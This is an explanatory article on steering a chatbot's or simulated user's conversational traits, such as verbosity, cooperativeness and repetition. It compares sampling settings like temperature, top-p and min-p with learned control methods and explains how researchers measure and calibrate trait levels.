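# Steering a Chatbot's Conversational Traits at Decoding Time: Sampling and Learned Control Compared

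## What does steering a chatbot's manner mean?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, today usually using a large language model, which is a statistical model of text. Steering its manner means changing how it talks while changing the information it gives as little as possible. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. A terse chatbot answers "Seven minutes." A talkative one answers that seven minutes in boiling water gives a yolk that has just set, adds that a cold rinse makes the shell easier to peel, and asks whether the user likes a soft yolk. A repetitive one answers "Boil it for seven minutes. Seven minutes is right, so set a timer for seven minutes." All three give the same cooking time, but a developer may well want the terse reply for a voice assistant in a busy kitchen and the talkative one for a cookery tutor.

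Conversational traits are measurable features of how a speaker converses, such as message length, question-asking and repetition. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues controlled four of a chatbot's traits: repetition, specificity (how rare or generic the words are), how closely a reply relates to the partner's last remark, and how often the chatbot asks questions. In *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants* (2024), Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães steered a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation, usually to test an assistant. Four of their traits shape the whole conversation: engagement (how long the user stays), cooperativeness (how far the user keeps to the task), exploration (how often the user tries optional features) and tolerance (how many system mistakes the user puts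 up with). Verbosity, emotion, fluency and repetition shape the wording of each turn. Each trait is set to low, neutral or high, so a simulated user can combine high fluency with low cooperativeness.

### Manner and content

The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, sorted the maxims that speakers normally observe into four categories. Three concern what a speaker says. Quantity means giving enough information and no more, Quality means saying what is true, and Relation means being relevant. The fourth, Manner, concerns "how what is said is to be said" and means being clear, orderly and brief.

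Verbosity falls under two of these headings. The repetitive reply about the egg violates Manner because it states one fact three times. The talkative reply falls under Quantity because it includes a peeling tip that nobody asked for. A researcher who measures verbosity by counting words will score both replies as long, although only the talkative one contains extra information.

Later research on style faces the same difficulty. Mukherjee and Dušek (2024), in *Text Style Transfer*, treat style as how a text expresses its meaning and content as its subject matter, but warn that the subject also influences a writer's choice of words. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) suggests that an attribute is a proper target for restyling only if changing it preserves the text's content. Repetition passes this test easily, but verbosity passes it only in part. Liang,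 Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, describe controlling generated text as largely about how a model expresses information, but they classify length as "content control", along with required keywords and fixed formats.

Cooperativeness is the hardest trait to separate from content. In the training dialogues of Ferreira and colleagues, an uncooperative simulated user interrupts a recipe to insult the system or ask what it can see. Over a whole conversation, such turns amount to a manner, but each one differs from "next step" in content as well as wording. Steering a trait therefore only approximately preserves content, and anyone who does it needs a separate check that the information survived.

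### How a model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000. From the text so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

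Suppose the chatbot has written "Seven minutes" and only three tokens could follow: a full stop with logit 2, a comma with logit 1, and the word "or" with logit 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Decoding turns such probabilities into text. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits from the longer text, and the program draws again. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, with the length of each piece proportional to its token's probability. This repeats until the program draws a special end-of-sequence token or the reply reaches a set limit.

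Even a trait of the whole reply, such as its length, results from sampling one token at a time. If the end-of-sequence token had a 2 percent probability at every step, replies would average 50 tokens; at 1 percent, they would average 100. In a real model this probability varies with the context, but a small shift repeated at each step can still make a chatbot much more talkative.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If that token has a probability of 0.45, greedy decoding picks it every time, while sampling picks it 45 percent of the time. Greedy decoding chooses each token without accounting for the ones that will follow, and it tends to get stuck in loops because each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely.

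Temperature adjusts how much chance enters. The program divides every logit by a number T before it applies the softmax, so that the probability of token i becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the three tokens after "Seven minutes" the effect is as follows.

| Temperature | Full stop (logit 2) | Comma (logit 1) | "or" (logit 0) |
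|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At T = 1 the full stop is 2.7 times as likely as the comma. This ratio rises to 7.4 at T = 0.5 and falls to 1.6 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy decoding. As T grows, all tokens approach the same probability.

Temperature never removes a token altogether, so the thousands of tokens that would be absurd at any given point can still be picked. Aboulalaâ puts their combined probability at a typical 3 percent. At that rate, a program that draws 500 tokens from the unaltered distribution will almost certainly pick at least one of them, and the model has to continue from the mistake. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, removes the least likely tokens. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose total reaches a threshold p, and rescales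 their probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the full stop and the comma together reach 0.91, so "or" drops out and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 2 the same two tokens reach only 0.81, so all three stay in.

Temperature and top-p act only on the probabilities of words, not their meanings. Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between tokens without changing their order, and top-p only removes the least likely tokens. In the egg example, a higher temperature makes the full stop rarer, so the sentence runs on more often. If the comma had the highest logit and the full stop the second highest, a higher temperature would make the full stop more common. Whether raising the temperature makes an assistant chattier therefore depends on which tokens are already most likely.

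### Where a trait can enter

There are five points at which a developer can impose a trait. In order, from the input to the finished reply, they are:

1. The prompt. An instruction such as "answer in one sentence" becomes part of the text from which the model computes its logits.
2. The weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training. Further training on terse replies makes terse continuations more probable.
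3. The activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way from text to logits. The program can add a steering vector, a direction among those numbers that goes with more or less of the trait.
4. The next-token probabilities. The program can raise the full stop, or lower the words that tend to open another sentence, just before the draw.
5. The choice among finished replies. The program samples several complete replies and keeps the one that fits the trait best.

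Researchers differ on how much of this counts as decoding. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reserve the word for procedures that turn the model's output probabilities into text, and put changes to activations in a separate category. Decoding-time steering is a wider term for any change to a trait that takes effect while the model is producing text and leaves the base model's weights unchanged, even if it uses small added parts trained beforehand. Methods also differ in the access they require. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, note that methods that work on whole replies can often treat the model as a black box, whereas methods that work on single tokens generally need its logits or probabilities, which commercial services increasingly withhold.

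Three kinds of trained component recur in this work. An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and thin matrices of rank 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers and leaves the original 16.8 million unchanged. A classifier estimates the probability that a text has some attribute, such as terseness. A reward model gives a whole reply a single score, given the prompt. According to *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), developers typically train it on pairs of replies labelled with which one was preferred, or adapt it from a language model.

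Welleck and colleagues give a general formula for the goal of many of these methods, which is to sample each possible reply y with a probability proportional to p(y) · c(y). Here p(y) is the model's own probability for the reply, and c(y) measures how well the reply fits what the developer wants. If a classifier supplies c(y), the developer can raise its estimate to a power β, called the control strength, which sets how strongly the method steers.

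In a small example, the model on its own gives the terse egg reply with probability 0.2, the talkative one with 0.7 and the repetitive one with 0.1, and a classifier rates their chances of counting as terse at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The probability of the terse reply rises to 0.67 with β = 1 and to 0.94 with β = 2. Doubling the control strength does not double that probability, so both need to be reported. The sum is easy with three replies, but a real model has far too many possible replies to add up, so practical methods approximate the target, either token by token or from a handful of samples.

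### Sampling-based and learned control

Plain sampling draws tokens from the model's own distribution, adjusted only by general settings such as temperature, top-p or a penalty on repeated tokens. In sampling-based control, a developer tries to produce a trait by tuning these settings, choosing among sampled replies, or picking at random which of several models writes the next reply. Learned control uses something a developer has trained or estimated from examples of the trait, such as a classifier, an adapter, a steering vector, or a control setting, which is a label the model learned in training to associate with a certain amount of the trait. Learned control can move a less probable token above a more probable one because it suits the trait, which temperature cannot do.

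Many systems combine sampling with learned control. Ferreira and colleagues give their simulated users trait-specific adapters, a form of learned control, and then sample the tokens because greedy decoding produced repetitive dialogues that hardly varied. Choosing among sampled replies counts as sampling-based, but the choice may be made by a trained reward model. See and colleagues train a control setting into their chatbot and also adjust the scores of individual words while it writes. Their chatbot uses beam search, which carries forward the most probable partial replies and involves no chance, so learned control does not require sampling. Most learned methods still sample, and their output then depends on the temperature as well as the trained part. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the sampling settings fixed while switching the trained part on and off.

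### Assistant and simulated user

The same techniques work whether a model plays the chatbot or the person talking to it, because in both roles it repeatedly computes logits, draws a token and appends it to the text. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) use records of real people talking to a chatbot to train a model to produce the person's turns rather than the chatbot's replies. According to them, a base model, which has learned from general text but has not been trained as an assistant, is neutral between the two roles, and later training can push it towards either.

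Success means different things for an assistant and a simulated user. An assistant should be good to talk to, so See and colleagues had people converse with their chatbot and judge the conversation. A simulated user should resemble the people it stands in for, including their faults, so Ferreira and colleagues compare the traits of their simulated dialogues with those of reference dialogues built from real users' requests. Hesitant, garbled sentences are a defect in an assistant but the intended result in a simulated user with fluency set to low. Simulated users also commonly fail by behaving too well. Naous and colleagues point out that an assistant model told to play a user tends to be cooperative and well organised and rarely ends the conversation, and that testing against it can make an assistant look better than it is.

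A simulated user can be judged by its usefulness as well as its likeness. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) propose training an assistant in conversation with the simulated user, then testing whether real people prefer the result. They say the right measure is still contested. The choice matters for steering because a trait setting that closely matches the reference dialogues could still produce a poor training partner.

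## How are traits measured and given levels?

A developer who wants a talkative chatbot, or a talkative simulated user to test one, needs a numerical measure of talkativeness. Ferreira and colleagues defined a measure for each of their eight traits after studying 3,600 recorded conversations in which people used an Alexa device to work through recipes and home-repair tasks. A program can compute all eight from a transcript by counting or by running a small classifier. Each measure only approximates its trait, so a simulated user can match the target value without behaving as the trait's name suggests.

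### What each number counts

Engagement is the number of turns in the conversation, where a turn is one user utterance and the system's reply. Length often reflects interest. Many real users left early because they were only trying out the device or had picked the wrong task. But a cook who asks for the same step four times because the instruction makes no sense scores as more engaged than one who finishes a short recipe without trouble. To tell confusion from interest, a researcher would also have to count something else, such as requests to repeat a step.

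Cooperativeness is the share of the user's utterances whose intent, or purpose, belongs to the task. Ferreira and colleagues list fourteen intents and count nine as cooperative, including asking for the next step, asking about an ingredient and stopping. Small talk, requests for a different task, inappropriate requests and anything the system cannot interpret lower the score. Thanking the device therefore lowers a user's score, as does a clear request that the system cannot interpret because of a speech recognition error. A user who only asks for fun facts and never starts cooking gets a perfect score. Excluding requests for "next" lowers the average for real users from 94 to 60 percent.

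Verbosity is the average number of words per utterance, so "um next step next step" scores higher than "how much salt". Repetition is the word overlap between consecutive utterances. Someone who says "next" at every step scores as highly repetitive, even though it is the quickest command, and could avoid that score by alternating it with "continue". The measure also misses repetition within an utterance, such as a reply that says three times to cook the egg for seven minutes.

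Exploration is the share of utterances that use optional features, such as questions and ingredient substitutions. Asking for a sugar substitute counts as exploration even if the cook has run out of sugar and has to ask. Tolerance is the number of system mistakes the user puts up with divided by the number of turns, so every user scores zero if the system makes no mistakes. A user who accepts one mistake in four turns scores 0.25, and one who accepts two in twenty turns scores 0.10.

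Classifiers score emotion and fluency between 0 and 1. A high emotion score means a positive tone, so a furious user scores low, though the classifier may misread a sarcastic "great, wrong step again" as positive. Fluency covers hesitation and disruption but also speech-recognition errors, so someone who speaks clearly can score as disfluent if the recogniser handles their accent badly.

### Two kinds of cooperation

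Cooperation has a different meaning in economics, where it is a move in a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

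*How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Mizuki Sakai and colleagues in which three OpenAI models played this game repeatedly. Prompts set one personality trait at a time to its maximum or minimum. Agreeableness affected cooperation most, and the other traits had little effect. Greater cooperation also made models easier to exploit, especially the older ones. Newer models were more cautious with partners who defected.

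These results do not show how to make a simulated user cooperative in Ferreira and colleagues' sense. A user could stay on the recipe at every turn and still defect in every round of a game, or do the opposite. A claim that a method makes a model "more cooperative" therefore means little unless the researcher says what they counted.

### Building low, neutral and high

Ferreira and colleagues used their recordings to estimate how often each intent follows each other intent, rather than sorting the recordings into three groups. A program then wrote new dialogues by drawing an intent at each turn according to these probabilities, then drawing one of the phrasings that real users had used for that intent. A regular profile, with every trait at neutral, leaves the probabilities unchanged.

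For traits of the whole dialogue, the program changes the probability of certain intents. Low engagement doubles the probability of stopping, and high engagement halves it. Low cooperativeness multiplies the probability of off-task intents by 20, and high cooperativeness halves it. Low tolerance multiplies the probability of stopping by 10 for every system error so far, so two errors multiply it by 100. For exploration, the program moves a fifth of the probability from the most likely intents to optional features, or the reverse.

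Suppose a user stops with probability 0.10 at every turn, so the average conversation lasts 10 turns. Doubling the weight on stopping gives weights of 0.20 for stopping and 0.90 for continuing. After rescaling to add up to 1, the stopping probability is 0.18 and the average is 5.5 turns. Halving the weight on stopping instead gives a probability of 0.053 and an average of 19 turns. Although the two factors are reciprocals, doubling shortens the average conversation by 4.5 turns, while halving lengthens it by 9.

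For verbosity, emotion and fluency, the program scores the available phrasings and picks only from the bottom half for a low level or the top half for a high level. For repetition, it reuses earlier wording whenever it can if the profile is high and avoids doing so if the profile is low. For all other profiles, it has a 15 percent chance of reusing an earlier utterance exactly and a 15 percent chance of choosing one that overlaps with an earlier utterance.

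Chance can still produce a long conversation from a low-engagement profile, so the researchers added a filter. They generated 10,000 regular dialogues and computed the mean and standard deviation of each measure. They then kept a low dialogue only if it lay at least half a standard deviation below the regular mean, and a high one only if it lay at least half a standard deviation above. For engagement, with a mean of 9.38 turns and a standard deviation of 4.4, the cut-offs are about 7.2 and 11.6 turns. The dialogues that survived have these averages:

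| Trait | Measure | Low | Regular | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Turns | 4.65 | 9.38 | 15.55 |
| Cooperativeness | Share of on-task intents | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Exploration | Share of exploratory intents | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Tolerance | Mistakes tolerated per turn | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Verbosity | Words per utterance | 2.93 | 4.03 | 7.21 |
| Emotion | Classifier score | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
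| Fluency | Classifier score | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Word overlap | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The levels are in the right order but not evenly spaced. Low verbosity is 1.1 words below regular, and high verbosity is 3.2 words above it. Cooperativeness can fall further than it can rise because its maximum is 1.

Neighbouring levels also overlap, because the filter applies only to the low and high levels. If a measure followed a bell curve, about 31 percent of regular dialogues would fall beyond each cut-off. A four-turn conversation might come from a low-engagement user or a regular one, so the labels describe groups of dialogues better than single ones.

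The traits are also not independent. High-exploration dialogues average 4.60 words per utterance, above the high-verbosity cut-off of about 4.5, even though high verbosity was not requested, because questions take more words than "next". An evaluator who sees utterances grow longer therefore has to check whether the verbosity setting caused it.

### Other ways to state a level

A developer can also set cut-offs in advance, without a reference population. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer with 23 attributes: six demographic categories, twelve behavioural traits such as patience and verbosity, and five emotional states such as frustration. The traits and emotional states are numbers from 0 to 1. A value is low if it is under 0.35, high if it is 0.70 or more, and medium in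 between. A program then adds a written instruction for that level to the simulated customer's prompt. High assertiveness, for example, becomes a description of a direct, demanding and possibly blunt customer.

Buckets are easy to read but discard detail. Values of 0.36 and 0.69 produce the same instruction, but 0.70 produces a different one. The program also adds random noise to each behavioural trait so that customers with the same profile vary. At the default standard deviation of 0.08, a trait set at 0.68 has a 40 percent chance of landing in the high bucket, while one set at 0.50 changes bucket less than 4 percent of the time. Across all traits at this default, 14.7 percent changed bucket, and 3.1 percent of opening messages were near-duplicates. Lowering the standard deviation to 0.05 reduced bucket changes to 8.2 percent but increased near-duplicate openings to 12.4 percent.

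These numbers specify the requested trait levels, and a verbosity of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any set number of words. As evidence that the profiles matter, Khedar and colleagues report that the assistants under test reached their goal in 51.2 percent of conversations with the hardest profile and 67.0 percent with the easiest. The profiles evidently change how conversations go, but this difference doesn't show that customers with high verbosity wrote longer messages.

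A target rate can be compared directly with the result because both use the same unit. For example, a developer might ask for a question in half of an assistant's replies, then count the replies that contain one. See, Roller and colleagues took a similar approach when they controlled their chatbot's question-asking. This works only for features that can be counted, and only over many replies, since a single reply either contains a question or does not. Degree words such as "slightly" and "very" suit any trait but have no unit. A slider offers many settings, but equal steps on it may not produce equal changes in the trait.

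### Requested and realised intensity

All these schemes set a requested intensity, which can differ from the realised intensity, the amount of the trait in the output. Suppose a developer asks an assistant for replies of 20, 40, 60 and 80 words and gets average lengths of 30, 35, 40 and 90. The order is right, because each higher request produced longer replies. The spacing is poor, because equal steps in the request added 5, 5 and 50 words. Calibration, the match between request and result, is also poor, with errors of 10, 5, 20 and 10 words, or 11.25 on average. The developer should also check the spread at each setting, because an average of 40 words is little use if individual replies range from 5 to 75.

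Traits without a natural unit need a scale. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested assistant models' replies for anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, each at ten settings from 0 to 9. They measured conciseness by counting words. For the other four, they showed GPT-4 pairs of replies, asked which had more of the attribute, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another. A reply rated 100 points above another should be chosen as having more of the attribute 64 percent of the time. Human choices closely matched these predicted rates.

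The researchers then fixed a lowest and a highest desired rating and spaced the targets evenly between them. For setting c out of n settings, the target is

r*_c = R_min + (c / (n − 1)) × (R_max − R_min).

If ratings range from 900 to 2,100 across ten settings, setting 3 should yield an average rating of 1,300. The calibration error is the average distance between the actual ratings and these targets. Zhou and colleagues also reported the standard deviation at each setting and a relevance score, because a model's responses could match the target anger level while ignoring the question.

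The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date, but the results show how unreliable degree words can be. For formality on GPT-4, the calibration error was 0.73 with phrases chosen specifically for that model and trait, and 1.75 with a fixed list running from "extremely not" to "extremely". For conciseness, switching to the fixed list raised the error from 0.79 to 7.17. Phrases chosen for one model also usually worked badly on another. The phrase that produced the same fairly low level of formality was "Highly Inappropriate" for GPT-4 but much milder for Llama 2. Sometimes the order of the best phrases also differed between models.

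More recent work has applied similar tests to sliders. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a writing assistant whose user can turn a phrase such as "formal" into a slider. At each token, the program computes the log-probabilities with and without the phrase in the prompt and multiplies the difference by a control strength λ:

log p_λ = log p_without + λ (log p_with − log p_without).

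Here λ = 0 removes the phrase, λ = 1 gives the ordinary prompt, and λ = 3 triples the phrase's effect on the log-probabilities. (The program then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.)

To test the sliders, the researchers requested seven intensities of 35 attributes, had a language model rate the results from 1 to 7, and fitted a straight line to the ratings. The ideal slope is 1, where each step in requested intensity raises the rating by one point. The slope averaged 0.61 for the sliders and 0.32 for a prompt with a numerical instruction such as "formality: 2/7". Moving from the lowest to the highest setting therefore raised the rating by about 3.7 points with the slider and 1.9 with the prompt, out of a possible 6. A separate analysis with a different judge gave slopes of 0.576 and 0.306.

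A slope can be a perfect 1 even when every result is wrong. For example, requests of 1, 2 and 3 could produce ratings of 4, 5 and 6, each three points too high. A slope can also average over a flat stretch, and that happened here. The seven settings ran from λ = −10 to λ = 10 in steps of 3.33. The effect grew until λ reached about 3.33 and then levelled off, so the top three settings did nearly the same thing. Zhang and colleagues sensibly limited the finished slider to values from 0 to 3, but the only tested value in that range was 0. The reported slopes are therefore little evidence of how evenly the finished slider responds.

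Attributes responded differently. The slope for "tense" rose from 0.10 with the prompt to 0.99 with the slider, but the slope for "friendly" fell from 0.34 to 0.10 and for "warmth" from 0.40 to 0.25. For "generous", the slider's slope was −0.08, meaning that raising the slider slightly lowered the rating. A developer who wants a friendlier chatbot would have done better with the prompt, despite the slider's higher average. The ratings are also rough, since the first judge agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

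### Comparing whole distributions

Ferreira and colleagues compare distributions of traits, because averages can match even when the conversations differ. For example, if half of real users leave after 2 turns and half stay for 16, a simulated user who always stays for 9 matches the average but not the behavior of any real user. The paper uses one distance measure for turns and words and another for the other six traits.

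The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount that the values in one set have to move to match those in another. If three reference conversations last 4, 8 and 12 turns and three simulated ones last 5, 8 and 14, pairing them in order of length gives differences of 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1 turn. For the user who always stays for 9 turns, the distance is 7 turns, even though the averages agree.

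The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A cumulative distribution gives the share of conversations that score at or below each value. Suppose four reference conversations have cooperativeness scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and four simulated ones have scores of 0.65, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. All of the reference conversations score 0.80 or below, but only a quarter of the simulated ones do. The gap at 0.80 is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. No other score gives a larger gap, so the K-S distance is 0.75.

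Zero means a perfect match on both measures, but other values can't be compared between them. Wasserstein distances are in turns or words and have no fixed maximum, while K-S distances run from 0 to 1 and ignore how far apart the values are. If every reference score were 0.80 and every simulated score 0.81, the K-S distance would be 1, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance only 0.01. Two samples of 100 and 1,000 dialogues from the same continuous distribution will differ by chance by a K-S distance of about 0.09 on average, so scores near that level are hard to tell from a perfect match.

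Ferreira and colleagues score their simulated users by comparing them with dialogues that their own program wrote and filtered. A distance of zero for high verbosity would therefore mean only that the simulated user reproduces their definition of a talkative cook, which real talkative cooks may not fit.

### Labels that depend on the ending

The number of turns in a conversation is known only once it is over. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) argue that labels known only at the end can corrupt a simulated user. In the practice they criticise, researchers label complete conversations between people and an assistant with something like "ends up frustrated", then train a model to write the user's turns given that label. If the assistant's bad answers caused the frustration, the label carries information about those answers into the user's first turn,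 before the assistant has given any. The simulated user then becomes frustrated even when talking to a much better assistant. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias.

They illustrate it with a shopping assistant that can recommend one of two items. Users buy the good item 80 percent of the time and the poor one 20 percent. An old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulated user trained on those conversations, labeled by whether the user bought, learns a purchase rate of 50 percent. A new assistant that always recommends the good item should succeed 80 percent of the time. But if the test draws labels at the old rate, the new assistant still succeeds only 50 percent of the time, so the test shows no improvement.

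In an experiment on records of people using a chatbot, the real conversations averaged 4.31 turns. Conversations with a simulated user averaged 7.37 turns when it was trained with summaries of whole conversations, and 4.78 when it was trained to write down the user's current state before each message, using only what had happened so far. The turn count supports the argument better than some of the other results do. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4 percent of conversations, compared with 28.7 percent for the simulated user trained with summaries. But a simulated user trained with no label did so in only 32.3 percent, so most of the shortfall must have a cause other than the summaries.

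A test of frustration gives clearer evidence. Real people showed frustration in 8 to 13 percent of conversations with four shopping assistants. Simulated users labeled "ends frustrated" showed it in 75 to 78 percent with every assistant. The researchers then gave a simulated user low patience at the start and let its mood respond to events. It became frustrated in 38.6 percent of conversations with a dry, long-winded assistant but only 9.8 percent with an empathetic one, so the test again showed a difference between assistants.

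Measuring engagement by the number of turns risks the same bias if the counts come from real conversations. People leave when an assistant disappoints them, so a label such as "stayed for 15 turns" partly reflects how well the assistant did. A simulated user trained on that label may keep talking to a bad assistant because the people in its training data were talking to a good one.

Ferreira and colleagues' levels are less exposed to this problem. Before the dialogue begins, their program changes the probability of stopping, which is the kind of control that Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend. The filter does select by final length, but system errors raise the probability of stopping only in low-tolerance dialogues, so for engagement, final length is a weak indicator of how good the system's answers were. Tolerance is more exposed because its filter uses a score that depends directly on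 the system's mistakes.

This protection makes the dialogues less realistic, since a highly engaged user in them has little reason to leave after a string of bad answers. A developer can check for this problem, whatever its cause, by running the same engagement level against a good assistant and a deliberately poor one. If the conversations are equally long, the engagement setting is determining the outcome that the test was supposed to measure.

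## What can sampling settings change?

Sampling settings are the easiest way to try to change a trait, because most software for running models already includes them and they need no examples of the trait. They can change how varied, repetitive or long an assistant's or simulated user's text is, but they don't directly control traits that depend on meaning.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

A higher temperature can change the length of replies as well as their wording, though not always usefully. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on school maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On the exam questions, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy between 0.7 and 1.3. Their share of replies that hit the length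 limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while they gave no more wrong answers than before. In a sample of such cut-off replies from one of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, all those written at 1.3 had degenerated into incoherent text. A word count would score that model as more verbose at 1.3, although the extra words added no content.

Min-p sampling, proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), is a way to keep text coherent at high temperatures by discarding every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, a top token at 0.9 sets the cut-off at 0.09, and a top token at 0.2 sets it at 0.02. Min-p therefore keeps few tokens when one is much more probable than the rest, and more when several are plausible. In one of the paper's examples, the obvious next word in a sentence about rainbows is "light", which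 has a probability of 98.3 percent at temperature 1 but 34.4 percent at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p raises this only to 38.2 percent, because it must keep many unlikely tokens to reach its probability total. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", and raises "light" to 80.9 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether min-p improves the text. On school maths with the model Mistral 7B at temperature 1.5, Nguyen and colleagues reported 18.4 percent accuracy for min-p and 0.7 percent for top-p. But both scored about 36 percent at temperature 0.7, so min-p only reduced a loss that a lower temperature would have avoided. Nguyen and colleagues also reported that human raters preferred min-p, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the analysis had left out a third of the ratings. With these restored, only one of twelve comparisons favoured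 min-p after correction for multiple tests. They then ran the maths test on nine model families and sizes at 31 temperatures, with up to six values per sampler and three random seeds. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers when each had the same number of settings to choose from.

Later results fit both sides. In La Rosa's study, no truncation sampler (a rule that discards unlikely tokens, such as top-p or min-p) clearly beat plain temperature sampling at 0.7 or 1.0 on the models that tolerated high temperatures. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with 50 questions per task, the data could not rule out a true gain of up to 9 points. On the models that tolerated high temperatures poorly, every truncation sampler helped at 1.3. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with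 the original min-p paper, tested a coding assistant on 100 software issues. At temperature 1, the assistant resolved 33 to 37 percent of the issues, depending on the sampler. At 1.5, it resolved 50 percent with min-p and 1 percent with top-p.

Min-p therefore widens the range of usable temperatures. That could help a developer who wants a simulated user with more varied wording, but it does not make that user terse or talkative.

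### Why likely text falls into loops

Low temperatures carry the opposite risk: text built from the most probable words tends to become bland and repeat itself. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) drew wide attention to this problem, known as degeneration, and introduced top-p sampling as a remedy. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues found a strong correlation between such repetition and repetition in the training data.

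*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) separates how a loop starts from why it fails to end, in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose that in the training text the correct next step follows 70 percent of the time and a restatement of an earlier fact follows 30 percent of the time. A model that has not learned which of ten possible steps is correct will give each of them 7 percent. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, which is the most likely single option, and may pick it again when the same choice recurs. On competition maths problems, a small model looped in 30 percent of its greedy responses, while its teacher, a larger model, looped in 4 percent. A higher temperature removed most of the loops, but the small model's responses remained much longer than its teacher's.

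Truncation can make a repetition loop inescapable as the loop reinforces itself. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a loop is eight tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.95. Sampling from the unaltered distribution completes another copy with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, so the loop lasts for about two more copies on average. With top-p at 0.9, the loop's next token reaches the threshold by itself, so the program discards every alternative and the loop runs until the length limit. Min-p at 0.1 has the same effect once that token is more than ten times as probable as the next most probable one. Chen and Wang fed eleven models passages repeated up to 200 times. By the last ten repetitions, 71 to 100 percent of the passages had no way out of the loop under top-p at 0.9, while all of them still had one under unaltered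 sampling.

### Penalties and blocking

A penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formulas. For a token with logit z that has appeared n times (n ≥ 1), the repetition penalty θ gives

z′ = z/θ if z is positive, and z′ = z · θ if z is negative,

while the frequency penalty α and the presence penalty β give

z′ = z − αn − β.

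Suppose an assistant has written "Boil the second egg for seven", and the next token could be "minutes" (logit 3), "full" (logit 1) or "or" (logit 0). If only "minutes" has appeared before, its probability changes as follows.

| Setting | After 3 uses | After 10 uses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Repetition penalty 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Presence penalty 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Frequency penalty 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

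The sentence needs the word "minutes", but the formulas treat it like a needless repetition. Full stops and spaces are penalised even more because they occur so often. After twenty sentences, a frequency penalty of 0.3 subtracts 6 from the logit of a full stop, which divides its odds by about 400. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of this setting on long reasoning texts. With greedy decoding, the model QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then began repeating another.

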